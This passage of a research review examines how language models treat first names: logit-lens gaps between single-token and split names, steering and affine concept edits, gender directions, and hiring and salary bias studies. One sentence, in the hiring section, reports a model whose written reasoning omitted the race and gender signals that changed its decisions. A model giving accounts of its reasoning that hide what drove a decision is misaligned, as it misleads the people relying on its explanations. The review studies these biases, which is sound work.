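The weights come from SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. The researchers rescaled its ratings to run from −5 to 5. For the medical task, they reversed the signs so that words like "worried" and "ill", which indicate more concern, raise the score. A higher score on that task could help the patient see a doctor sooner, but it doesn't mean a better opinion of the patient.

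The table shows a worked example for the fellowship. The weights are the real ones and the probabilities are invented.

| Adjective | Weight | Single-token name | Split name |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| competent | 2.92 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| outstanding | 2.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| suitable | 1.56 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| promising | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| weak | −0.89 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
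| inadequate | −2.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| lacking | −3.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| **Score** | | **1.48** | **1.34** |

The gap is 0.14. "Excellent" contributes 0.02 × 5.00 = 0.10 of it, "lacking" 0.03 and "weak" 0.01.

Some of the weights are odd. "Competent" counts for more than "outstanding", and "promising" counts for little, although the fellowship score is supposed to measure promise. Nayeem and Rafiei therefore also report an unweighted measure, the shift in probability towards the adjectives with positive weights. This shift was between 2.2 and 2.7 percentage points on all four tasks, so the direction of the average result doesn't depend on the exact weights.

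The readout is a bigger source of uncertainty. Lincroft and colleagues point out that information that later layers use may not appear among a middle layer's highest-ranked words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) adds that very frequent words dominate the readouts of early layers, and that the final matrix may not suit a middle layer's vectors. The tuned lens method trains a small translator for each layer to reduce this mismatch, so repeating the measurements with it would be a useful check.

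The researchers used 100 of the 200 pairs to select the adjectives and one layer per model (layer 18 in Qwen, 12 in Llama and 10 in Ministral). They measured the gaps on the other 100 pairs, which protects the results from chance features of the first 100. But they chose each layer mainly because it had the strongest signal across the four tasks, so other layers would probably show smaller gaps.

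All three layers come after models of this kind normally finish combining the pieces of a word, which happens within the first one to five layers, according to Busigin and Pinter. The gaps are therefore unlikely to arise just because the models have not yet put the split names together.

### A large gap in Qwen and small ones elsewhere

On the 100 new pairs, the average gap was positive for every task. A positive gap means a higher score for the single-token name.

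| Task and trait | Qwen | Llama | Ministral | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.131 (0.096 to 0.168) |
| Hiring: competence | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.072 (0.055 to 0.091) |
| Clinical: concern | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.059 (0.048 to 0.072) |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.051 (0.041 to 0.061) |

Qwen accounts for at least 92% of each average. Llama's gaps are all reliably positive but much smaller. Ministral's are mixed, with a small but reliable gap in favour of split names in lending. The intervals in the last column reflect only the uncertainty from sampling names, and a different set of three models could give very different averages.

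Qwen's fellowship gap is 14 times as large as Llama's, but splitting a name may not matter 14 times as much in Qwen. Llama's gaps could all be small because its readout at layer 12 gives the adjectives nearly the same probabilities whatever the prompt. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's scores would make the models easier to compare.

The average gaps were positive in all eight groups of names. They were larger for women's names than for men's in the fellowship task (0.198 against 0.065) and the hiring task (0.100 against 0.044). Among the racial groups, Black names had the largest gap in every task (0.179 in the fellowship task, against 0.111 for White names). With only 25 pairs per racial group, the fellowship intervals for Black and White names overlap widely (0.108 to 0.250 and 0.053 to 0.176). Looser matches could also have enlarged the gap for Black names.

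### The gaps reverse before the output

Nayeem and Rafiei applied the same score to the three models' final predictions. The hiring gap changed from 0.072 to −0.100 and the clinical gap from 0.059 to −0.213, with both new intervals entirely below zero. In these predictions, therefore, applicants with split names scored as more competent, and patients with split names as more worrying, than those with single-token names. The fellowship gap shrank to −0.027, which could be due to chance. Only the lending gap still favoured single-token names, at 0.081.

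An extension to eight models shows the same reversal. The table gives the fellowship and hiring results, with the layer the researchers chose for each model.

| Model | Layer | Fellowship, middle | Fellowship, output | Hiring, middle | Hiring, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30 | 0.271 | 0.085 | 0.212 | −0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.029 | −0.109 | 0.015 | −0.206 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 25 | 0.016 | −0.061 | 0.004 | −0.067 |
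| Aya Expanse 8B | 8 | 0.421 | −0.128 | 0.494 | −0.073 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 | 0.000 | −0.268 | 0.000 | −0.456 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2 | 0.115 | −0.191 | −0.001 | −0.454 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 16 | 0.151 | −0.315 | 0.035 | −0.231 |
| Phi-4 | 27 | 0.461 | 0.054 | 0.301 | 0.012 |

Four tasks and eight models give 32 gaps at each stage. In the middle layers, 23 are positive, 20 of them reliably. At the output, 22 are negative, 20 of them with intervals entirely below zero. For hiring, seven of the eight models reliably gave higher output scores to the split names.

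Alignment training can't be the general explanation, because Llama, Ministral, OLMo and the smaller Gemma are base models and have had none. Later layers may counteract the earlier difference. The middle-layer scores may also never have been an early version of the answer. The readout treats a middle-layer vector as if it were a final one, but a direction that resembles "excellent" in the final layer may have another function in earlier layers.

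Some results support this second explanation. At layer 5 of Gemma 3 1B, the gap was 0.000 for three tasks but 1.238 for clinical concern. The readout probably gave nearly all the probability to one adjective in those three tasks, whatever the name. Qwen's lending gap was 0.154 at layer 18, −0.070 at layer 30 (possibly by chance) and 0.179 at the output. The extension used only adjectives that are single tokens in all eight models, so part of this change may come from the adjectives.

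The gaps also vary with model size. When Nayeem and Rafiei repeated the main experiment with three models of about eight billion parameters, the average fellowship gap fell from 0.131 to 0.013, while the clinical gap rose from 0.059 to 0.160. All four averages were positive. But because the fellowship gap changed tenfold between models from the same developers, these results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies use.

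Nayeem and Rafiei also compared base models with versions trained further. Each cell gives the base model's value first, then the further trained version's.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 → 18 | 12 → 12 | 2 → 25 |
| Fellowship gap | 0.002 → 0.326 | 0.026 → 0.023 | 0.098 → 0.000 |
| Hiring gap | 0.149 → 0.142 | 0.013 → 0.016 | −0.001 → 0.000 |
| Clinical gap | 1.539 → −0.056 | 0.004 → 0.026 | 0.009 → 0.000 |
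| Lending gap | 0.040 → 0.046 | 0.002 → 0.002 | 0.000 → 0.264 |

They conclude that further training can preserve, weaken or redirect the gaps. But they read the two versions of Qwen and Gemma at very different layers, so the changes in those models may come from the layer rather than the training. They read only Llama at the same layer in both versions, and its gaps hardly changed, except for the clinical gap, which grew.

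### Repeating the result with new names

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the gaps carry over to new names by subtracting the average gap in the first 100 pairs from the gaps in the other 100. The average fellowship gap fell 96.6%, from 0.131 to 0.004. The average gap fell 88.3% for hiring, 88.2% for clinical concern and 72.9% for lending.

The result shows that the average gap replicates, but it doesn't mean the researchers can predict the gap for a particular pair. They subtracted the same number from every pair for a given model, task and level of evidence, which leaves the differences between pairs unchanged. The interval for the fellowship gap was 0.074 wide both before and after the subtraction. With 100 pairs, that width implies that individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 0.19. If they were roughly normally distributed around 0.131, about a quarter of the pairs had a gap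 in favour of the split name.

The researchers also found a correlation of 0.992 between the two halves across all 36 combinations of model, task and evidence level. Qwen has larger gaps than the other models in both halves, which would probably produce a high correlation on its own. For a stricter test, they shuffled the tasks and evidence levels within each model. This raised the typical error from 0.009 to 0.036, so the two halves also agree on which tasks and evidence levels have larger gaps.

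Agreement between the halves doesn't help separate the effect of token count from that of training frequency. Both halves came from the same matching procedure, so if the single-token names in one half occurred more often in the training text than the split names, those in the other half probably did too.

### Moving a choice by editing the vectors

In the last experiment, the models had to choose between the two names in a pair, given the same facts about both. Nayeem and Rafiei used a separate set of 200 pairs. For each model, they built a direction d that separates the vectors of favourable adjectives from those of unfavourable ones, and edited the vectors at the two names in opposite ways:

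forward edit: single-token name + αd, split name − αd

reverse edit: single-token name − αd, split name + αd

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The contrast is the probability of choosing the single-token name after the forward edit minus the probability after the reverse edit. It was 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. The choice moved in the expected direction for all 200 pairs in Qwen and Llama, and for 195 in Ministral.

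Three controls tested whether any edit of this kind would have worked. One used a direction from an unrelated task, another mixed up the favourable and unfavourable adjectives, and the third used random directions. In Qwen and Llama, the real direction had a larger effect than all three. In Ministral, its lead was less clear at layer 10, but at layer 8 its contrast was 0.142, larger than that of every control. This is good evidence that the direction can influence a choice and that the effect depends on what the direction represents.

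A contrast of 0.15 is not evidence that the natural difference between single-token and split names affects which name a model chooses. Probabilities of 0.58 and 0.43 give that contrast, but so do 0.48 and 0.33. The unedited model may have no preference in the first case, but it probably prefers the split name in the second. Nayeem and Rafiei do not report how often the models chose each name without an edit.

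The direction d also comes from adjectives, not from a comparison of the two kinds of name. The researchers measured the gap at the word "seems" in a prompt about one candidate, but made the edits at the names in a prompt about two candidates. No result shows that single-token and split names differ along d at the positions they edited.

The forward and reverse edits each move the two names in opposite directions, so the difference between the names shifts by 4αd from one edit to the other. If the effect is proportional to the size of the edit, moving one name by αd would change the probability by only about 0.04. The natural difference along d could be much smaller than αd, and its effect would then be smaller still.

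Other experiments suggest this is a serious possibility. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Llama to translate words from English to Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. They compared the effects with those of a reference edit that copied in vectors from a correct prompt at every remaining layer. Steering achieved 82% of the reference effect in Llama and 54% in Qwen, but with vectors 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change. When they shortened the vectors to the natural length, the effects fell below 2%. The study covers only one task and one layer per model.

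An edit can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common methods produce vectors outside a model's natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part of the vector, but misleading if that part activates such a pathway.

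That may be rare in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for signs of it in successful edits to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of these edits depended on neurons active outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one grammar task, but only with a method that deliberately avoided the main direction for that task. Their check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

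A smaller edit would give a more direct answer. For each pair, researchers could measure how far apart the two names naturally are along the direction:

δ = d · (h for the single-token name − h for the split name) / |d|²

Here h is the vector at the name. Adding δd to the split name's vector would remove exactly the natural difference along d. If the model then chose the split name more often, that difference would affect its choice. If nothing changed, the difference along d would not affect the choice at that position, even though a large edit can change it.

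### What splitting could contribute to racial bias

All the gaps compare names within the same group, such as two Black women's names. Multiplying a gap by the difference in the share of split names between two groups estimates how much splitting would affect a comparison between them. In the survey, 87.9% of Black women's names were split in every tokenizer, compared with 35.2% of White men's, a difference of 52.7 percentage points. With the middle-layer hiring gap of 0.072, splitting would lower the average score for Black women's names by 0.038 relative to White men's. With the output gap of −0.100, it would raise it by 0.053.

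This rough calculation assumes that the gap is the same in every group and that splitting causes all of it. It also counts each name once, although most people have common names, which tokenizers usually keep whole. But it shows that the choice of layer determines which group appears to be at a disadvantage. An employer who uses one of these models sees only its output, where the hiring gap would favour the group with more split names.

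Nayeem and Rafiei present NameTrace as a measurement that comes before behaviour and don't claim that it shows discrimination. They recommend that anyone running a name-swap test check how the tokenizer treats each name, then balance the names by token count or report the results separately. This is sensible even if splitting doesn't affect decisions, because it removes one possible explanation for a difference. Balancing token count alone would not control for training frequency.

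The most informative addition would be the models' unedited choices between the paired names. The models should choose the single-token name for the internship more than half the time if the middle-layer gap drives decisions, and the split name more often if the output score is the better guide. The forced choices in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* showed no visible trend with token count, which gives some reason to expect neither preference. But that study used only popular names and didn't match them, so it could easily have missed a small preference in either direction.

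## Race and gender directions in name vectors, and their effect on decisions

Nayeem and Rafiei compared names within the same racial and gender group, so the gaps they found reveal little about how a model represents race and gender. Two other studies looked for these attributes in models' vectors. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) measured the gender that four models associate with 470 names and compared it with the models' guesses about people's occupations. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) neutralised race and gender in the vectors of models screening résumés, which removed most of a bias in favour of Black and female applicants. Neither study varied how frequent the names were.

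### A gender direction from nine word pairs

The simplest gender direction is the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". But the two words in any one pair also differ in other ways, so An and colleagues combined nine pairs, including "woman" and "man" and "daughter" and "son". They left out Mary and John, a pair earlier researchers had used, so that no first name would help define the direction. For each word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and added 3,000 containing its partner, with the partner replaced by the word. They averaged the word's contextual embeddings over all 6,000 sentences.

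Next they subtracted each pair's midpoint and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Suppose this puts "she" and "he" at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and "woman" and "man" at (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). The squares of the first entries add up to 4 and those of the second entries to 1. The first component is therefore (1, 0), which accounts for 80% of the variation. The difference in the second entry has opposite signs in the two pairs, so it doesn't affect the direction.

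In the four models, the first component accounted for 32% to 42% of the variation. Nine pairs give at most nine components, so an average one would account for 11%. A name's femininity score is the dot product of its vector and the first component.

The researchers put all 470 names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged each name's results into one vector. They labelled a name female if more than half of its bearers were women. They then trained classifiers on 70% of the names and tested them on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of logistic regression, a standard linear probe, over five random splits.

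| Model | Full vector | Gender direction only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

With another classifier, naive Bayes, the full vectors gave 62% to 74%. The direction was fitted only to ordinary words but also sorted names, which is good evidence that the models represent gender similarly in both. In OLMo and Phi, the single score did better than the full vector. The classifier had to learn thousands of weights from only about 330 names, so it probably fitted accidental features of those names.

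The accuracy is modest for a list of mostly gendered names, and splitting names into several tokens may be one reason. When a gendered word had several tokens, An and colleagues averaged their vectors. If they did the same for names, the average for Khadijah would include the vector of its first token, which cannot reflect the letters after it. A probe would then do worse on split names even if the model represented their gender well at the last token.

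### Occupations move a name along the direction

An and colleagues also wrote prompts that name a person, state an occupation, and then repeat the name in a question about whether the person is male or female. Only the second mention of the name comes after the occupation, so only its vector can reflect the occupation. That vector was more feminine after a mostly female occupation, such as nurse, than after a mostly male one, such as comedian, and the probability of the answer "female" was also higher. In every model except OLMo, strongly gendered names kept their associated gender whatever the occupation, while ambiguous names shifted more.

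If a model has barely learned that a rare name belongs to women, the name's vector should therefore shift with the occupation, as an ambiguous name's does, even if nearly all the name's bearers are women. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the vectors of rare names change less with context overall, but these vectors could still change more along the gender direction. An and colleagues grouped the names by their share of female bearers, not by frequency, so their results don't settle whether rare names behave this way.

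### Does the direction predict biased guesses?

In the behavioural test, the models guessed people's occupations from biographies. For each of 28 occupations, the researchers took 270 biographies without names or pronouns, half of them about women, and inserted each of the 470 names into every biography. That made about 3.6 million prompts per model. In one biography of a dietitian, Llama answered "personal trainer" when the name was Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian" when it was Ivory, Laquinta or Bonnie.

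They calculated two numbers for each occupation:

bias coefficient = correlation between a name's share of female bearers and the share of biographies classified correctly with that name

internal coefficient = rank correlation between a name's femininity score and the average probability of the correct occupation

In Llama, the bias coefficient was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, so women's names helped the model recognise dietitians and made it miss pastors. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the bias coefficient and the internal coefficient was 0.61 in Llama, 0.76 in Mistral, 0.86 in OLMo and 0.90 in Phi. The internal coefficient failed to detect bias in some occupations, including nurse and journalist, and wrongly indicated it in others, such as physician and accountant.

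These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the two coefficients partly measure the same thing. The femininity score tracks the share of female bearers, and the probability of the correct occupation largely determines whether the model gets it right. Any property more common in women's names, such as ending in "a", would probably produce a similar correlation across occupations, even though a final letter is not a representation of gender. The study did not edit the vectors, so it can't show that the models use the direction when they predict an occupation.

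### A fair comparison of common and rare names

An and colleagues mention frequency and token count among the known influences on how models treat names, but they test neither. A fair test would be to train a probe on common names and check whether it works on rare ones, then do the reverse. Wolfe and Caliskan, Jeoung and colleagues, An and Rudinger, and Nayeem and Rafiei did not run this test either.

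Researchers would count how often each name appears in a model's public training text, divide the names into frequency bands, and give each band the same mix of token counts, genders and racial associations. They would hold back some names from each band for testing. The invented accuracies below show why they need all four combinations.

| Trained on | Tested on | If rare names encode gender differently | If rare names encode it more weakly |
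|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 90% | 90% |
| Common | Rare | 70% | 70% |
| Rare | Rare | 88% | 71% |
| Rare | Common | 72% | 85% |

In both cases, a researcher who trained a classifier only on common names would get 90% accuracy on common names and 70% on rare ones. Training a classifier on rare names distinguishes the two cases. If it reaches 88% on rare names, the model encodes their gender along a different direction, so an edit based on common names would partly miss rare ones. If it reaches only 71%, the model has learned less about the gender of rare names.

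Accuracy can also fall because the rare names all shift towards one end of the direction and land on the same side of the probe's cutoff. Researchers should therefore also report the probability that a randomly chosen woman's name scores higher than a randomly chosen man's name, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. Reliably detecting a drop from 85% to 75% takes about 250 test names in each band, so the samples would need to be larger than those of An and colleagues, who tested on about 140 names at a time.

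A probe can also score well because of what it learns itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" as a verb because it has memorised the word, not because the vector contains grammatical information. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks. The researcher gives each word a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and calculates:

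selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 65% on the random ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the property or relied on something else.

This control needs a change for names, because a probe can memorise random labels only for names it has trained on. On new names it would score about 50%, so the control would add nothing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that fit better. Its probes predict whether a vector copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all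 vectors from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position.

Researchers could replace position with the combination of frequency band and token count. If they give all names in a combination the same random label, a probe can predict the labels only from frequency and token count, and its accuracy measures how easily it can extract that information. If they instead shuffle the gender labels within each combination, they preserve the combination's share of women's names but break the link between individual names and gender. A gender probe that does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones was using only frequency and token count.

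### Biased decisions in realistic hiring prompts

Karvonen and Marks tested whether race and gender directions affect decisions. They gave models real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts gave little other context, the open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points.

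The bias returned when prompts included realistic details. When the prompt described Meta as the employer, using text from its public careers pages, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Across the main settings, gaps reached 12 points. They always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, and were generally smaller for gender.

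Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

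Karvonen and Marks then applied affine concept editing, which moves every vector to a neutral point along an attribute direction. In one dimension, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Run the model on prompts about White and Black people and average the vectors for each group. Suppose that the White average is 6 and the Black average is 2.
2. Subtract one average from the other to get the direction. Here it runs from 2 towards 6.
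3. Take the midpoint of the averages, (6 + 2)/2 = 4.
4. When the model processes a new résumé, replace each value along the direction with the midpoint. A value of 7 becomes 4, and so does a value of 1.

With longer vectors, the edit changes only the part that lies along the direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original vector, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. If v is (7, 3), u is (1, 0) and b is 4, the result is (4, 3). Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and in every layer.

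A simpler edit, called ablation, sets the value to 0 instead of the midpoint. In the example, 0 is lower than either group's average, so ablation would create vectors the model may rarely produce. Ablation worked in Gemma 2 and Mistral but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers also divided each entry of the direction by that entry's standard deviation before setting the length to 1. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 4, the scaled difference is (4, 0.5) and the direction becomes about (0.99, 0.12). This keeps entries with a wide spread from dominating but leaves part of the group difference in place. After the edit, the averages in this example would still differ by about 1.7 in the second entry, so a probe could tell the groups apart.

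The edit still reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. Its side effects were small in most models. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

Affine editing provides stronger causal evidence than NameTrace's edits, which pushed two names apart by a chosen amount. It removes a difference that the models already had, and the biased decisions largely disappear. The directions also worked on real résumés, although they came from synthetic prompts about many kinds of decision. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two smaller models, but that attempt cut bias by only about half and transferred poorly between prompts. Because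 affine editing applies at every token and layer, it can't show whether the bias depends on the vectors at the name or on information that the model has already carried to other tokens.

### How frequency can enter an attribute direction

A direction built from group averages contains everything that differs between the groups on average. Suppose that the first entry of a name's vector represents race and the second represents frequency:

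| Name | Vector | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Typical White name, common | (1, 3) | 2.83 |
| Typical Black name, rare | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Common Black name | (−1, 3) | 1.41 |
| Rare White name | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

The typical names differ by (2, 2), so the direction is (0.71, 0.71), an equal mix of race and frequency. The edit moves both typical names to (0, 2), which removes the difference between them. But the common Black name and the rare White name are at the midpoint along this direction, so the edit doesn't change either one, and the full racial difference between them remains. A test that used only typical names would make the edit look perfect. It also couldn't show whether the bias had come from race or from frequency.

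Token count could affect the race direction more mechanically, because Karvonen and Marks averaged the vectors over all token positions. Suppose every token of a name has a value of 10 along some direction and all other tokens have 0. A prompt with 99 other tokens and a single-token name averages 0.10, while the same prompt with a three-token name averages 0.29. If Black names have more tokens, the group averages will differ along this direction even if the model represents no racial difference there.

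Race directions are more prone to this problem than gender directions because English has no word pairs for race like "she" and "he". Researchers have used names instead since at least 2019, when *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* derived racial directions from names in static embeddings and checked that words such as "latino" and "hispanic" lay close to the direction for Hispanic names.

Word pairs don't remove the problem entirely. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe embeddings twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences that contained "boy". The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", and its angle to the other gender difference vectors also changed. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found that GloVe tends to make rare words look female, which could add to the apparent femininity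 of rare names.

Wang and colleagues removed one of the strongest general components of the embeddings before removing the gender direction. They then measured how much more accurately a system linked pronouns to occupations when the sentences matched gender stereotypes. On one set of sentences, this advantage was 29.0 points with the original embeddings, 19.7 after removing the gender direction alone and 7.7 after removing both. They chose the component because removing it worked best and did not show that it represented frequency, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that frequency had distorted the gender direction.

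One result suggests that Karvonen and Marks's directions contain more than name frequency. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the same edit greatly reduced this gap. Editing a direction that captured only first-name frequency should have had little effect here. A shared representation of race is the simpler explanation, although the colleges' names might also differ in frequency or token count.

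Even so, race and frequency could both contribute when the résumé includes a name. Researchers could rebuild the race direction from Black and White names with equal training frequencies and token counts, then check whether the edit still removes the gap. They could also build a frequency direction from common and rare names within the same group. If moving names to the midpoint of that direction also reduced the racial gap, part of the bias would depend on frequency. Common Black names and rare White names would be the most useful test cases because their race and frequency should have opposite effects on the decision.

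### Name effects in the hiring studies of 2026

Earlier hiring experiments produced conflicting results about which group models favour. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) had older models write emails accepting or rejecting applicants, given little more than a first name. The highest and lowest acceptance rates among six groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and Hispanic men's names had the lowest rate in three of the five models. The researchers used only names that occurred at least 1,000 times in voter data, but did not match the groups on frequency.

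Two studies from 2026 gave models full résumés instead. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

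The male versions also contained different descriptions, such as "decisive" instead of "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the applicant's name, title and pronouns. The table shows how much the male version of each raised the estimated salary. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Model | Name, title and pronouns (recruiter) | Descriptions (recruiter) | Name, title and pronouns (senior expert) | Descriptions (senior expert) |
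|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

The effect of the name alone could be even smaller, because "Mr." and "he/him" state the gender directly. Racial differences were inconsistent. With the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant in GPT-3.5 and none were in Llama. The versions for different racial groups also listed different affiliations, so these results don't isolate the effect of names.

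*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) studied hiring in two stages. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The summaries almost never included the name, so if a model read just the summary, the name could affect it only through the wording.

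Two models then scored applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the résumés themselves, they consistently scored some racial and gender groups higher than others. When GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence of each summary, it showed no significant difference between groups, but its scores for the same résumé varied more with the name. The table, which uses summaries written by Gemma, gives the share of name pairs that would receive different decisions if applicants needed at least a 6.

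| Text scored | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Names don't cause all of this variation. Models can produce different text from the same prompt. Nghiem and colleagues found that when changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the tone of the fourth sentence, repeating the prompt with the same name also caused a large shift 72 to 88% of the time. For most of these résumés, then, the wording was unstable even without a name change.

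Neither study reports controlling for training frequency or token count in its main analysis. Nghiem and colleagues came closest, finding that large shifts in tone were no more likely when two names differed in length. But length is only a rough guide to token count, and a worse one to frequency. Both studies also used older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so the effect sizes may differ in the leading models of late 2026.

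The directions of the gaps still limit what name frequency could explain. Women's names tend to be rarer, so a general penalty for rare names would fit the lower salaries that Keita and colleagues found for women, but not the preference for Black and female applicants in Karvonen and Marks's interview decisions. A general preference for rare names would fit only the interview result. Frequency could contribute to both results only if its effect changed with the model or the task, as the effect of token count did in NameTrace.

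Controlling for properties other than name frequency would not rule out frequency as the explanation. In the Twitter study by van Loon and colleagues, the link between embedding bias and racial attitudes remained after controlling for poverty, education, population and region, but not after controlling for the frequency of Black names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names per group, enough to estimate within each group whether more frequent first names receive higher salaries. An and colleagues could check their occupation results in a similar way with OLMo, because its training text is public.
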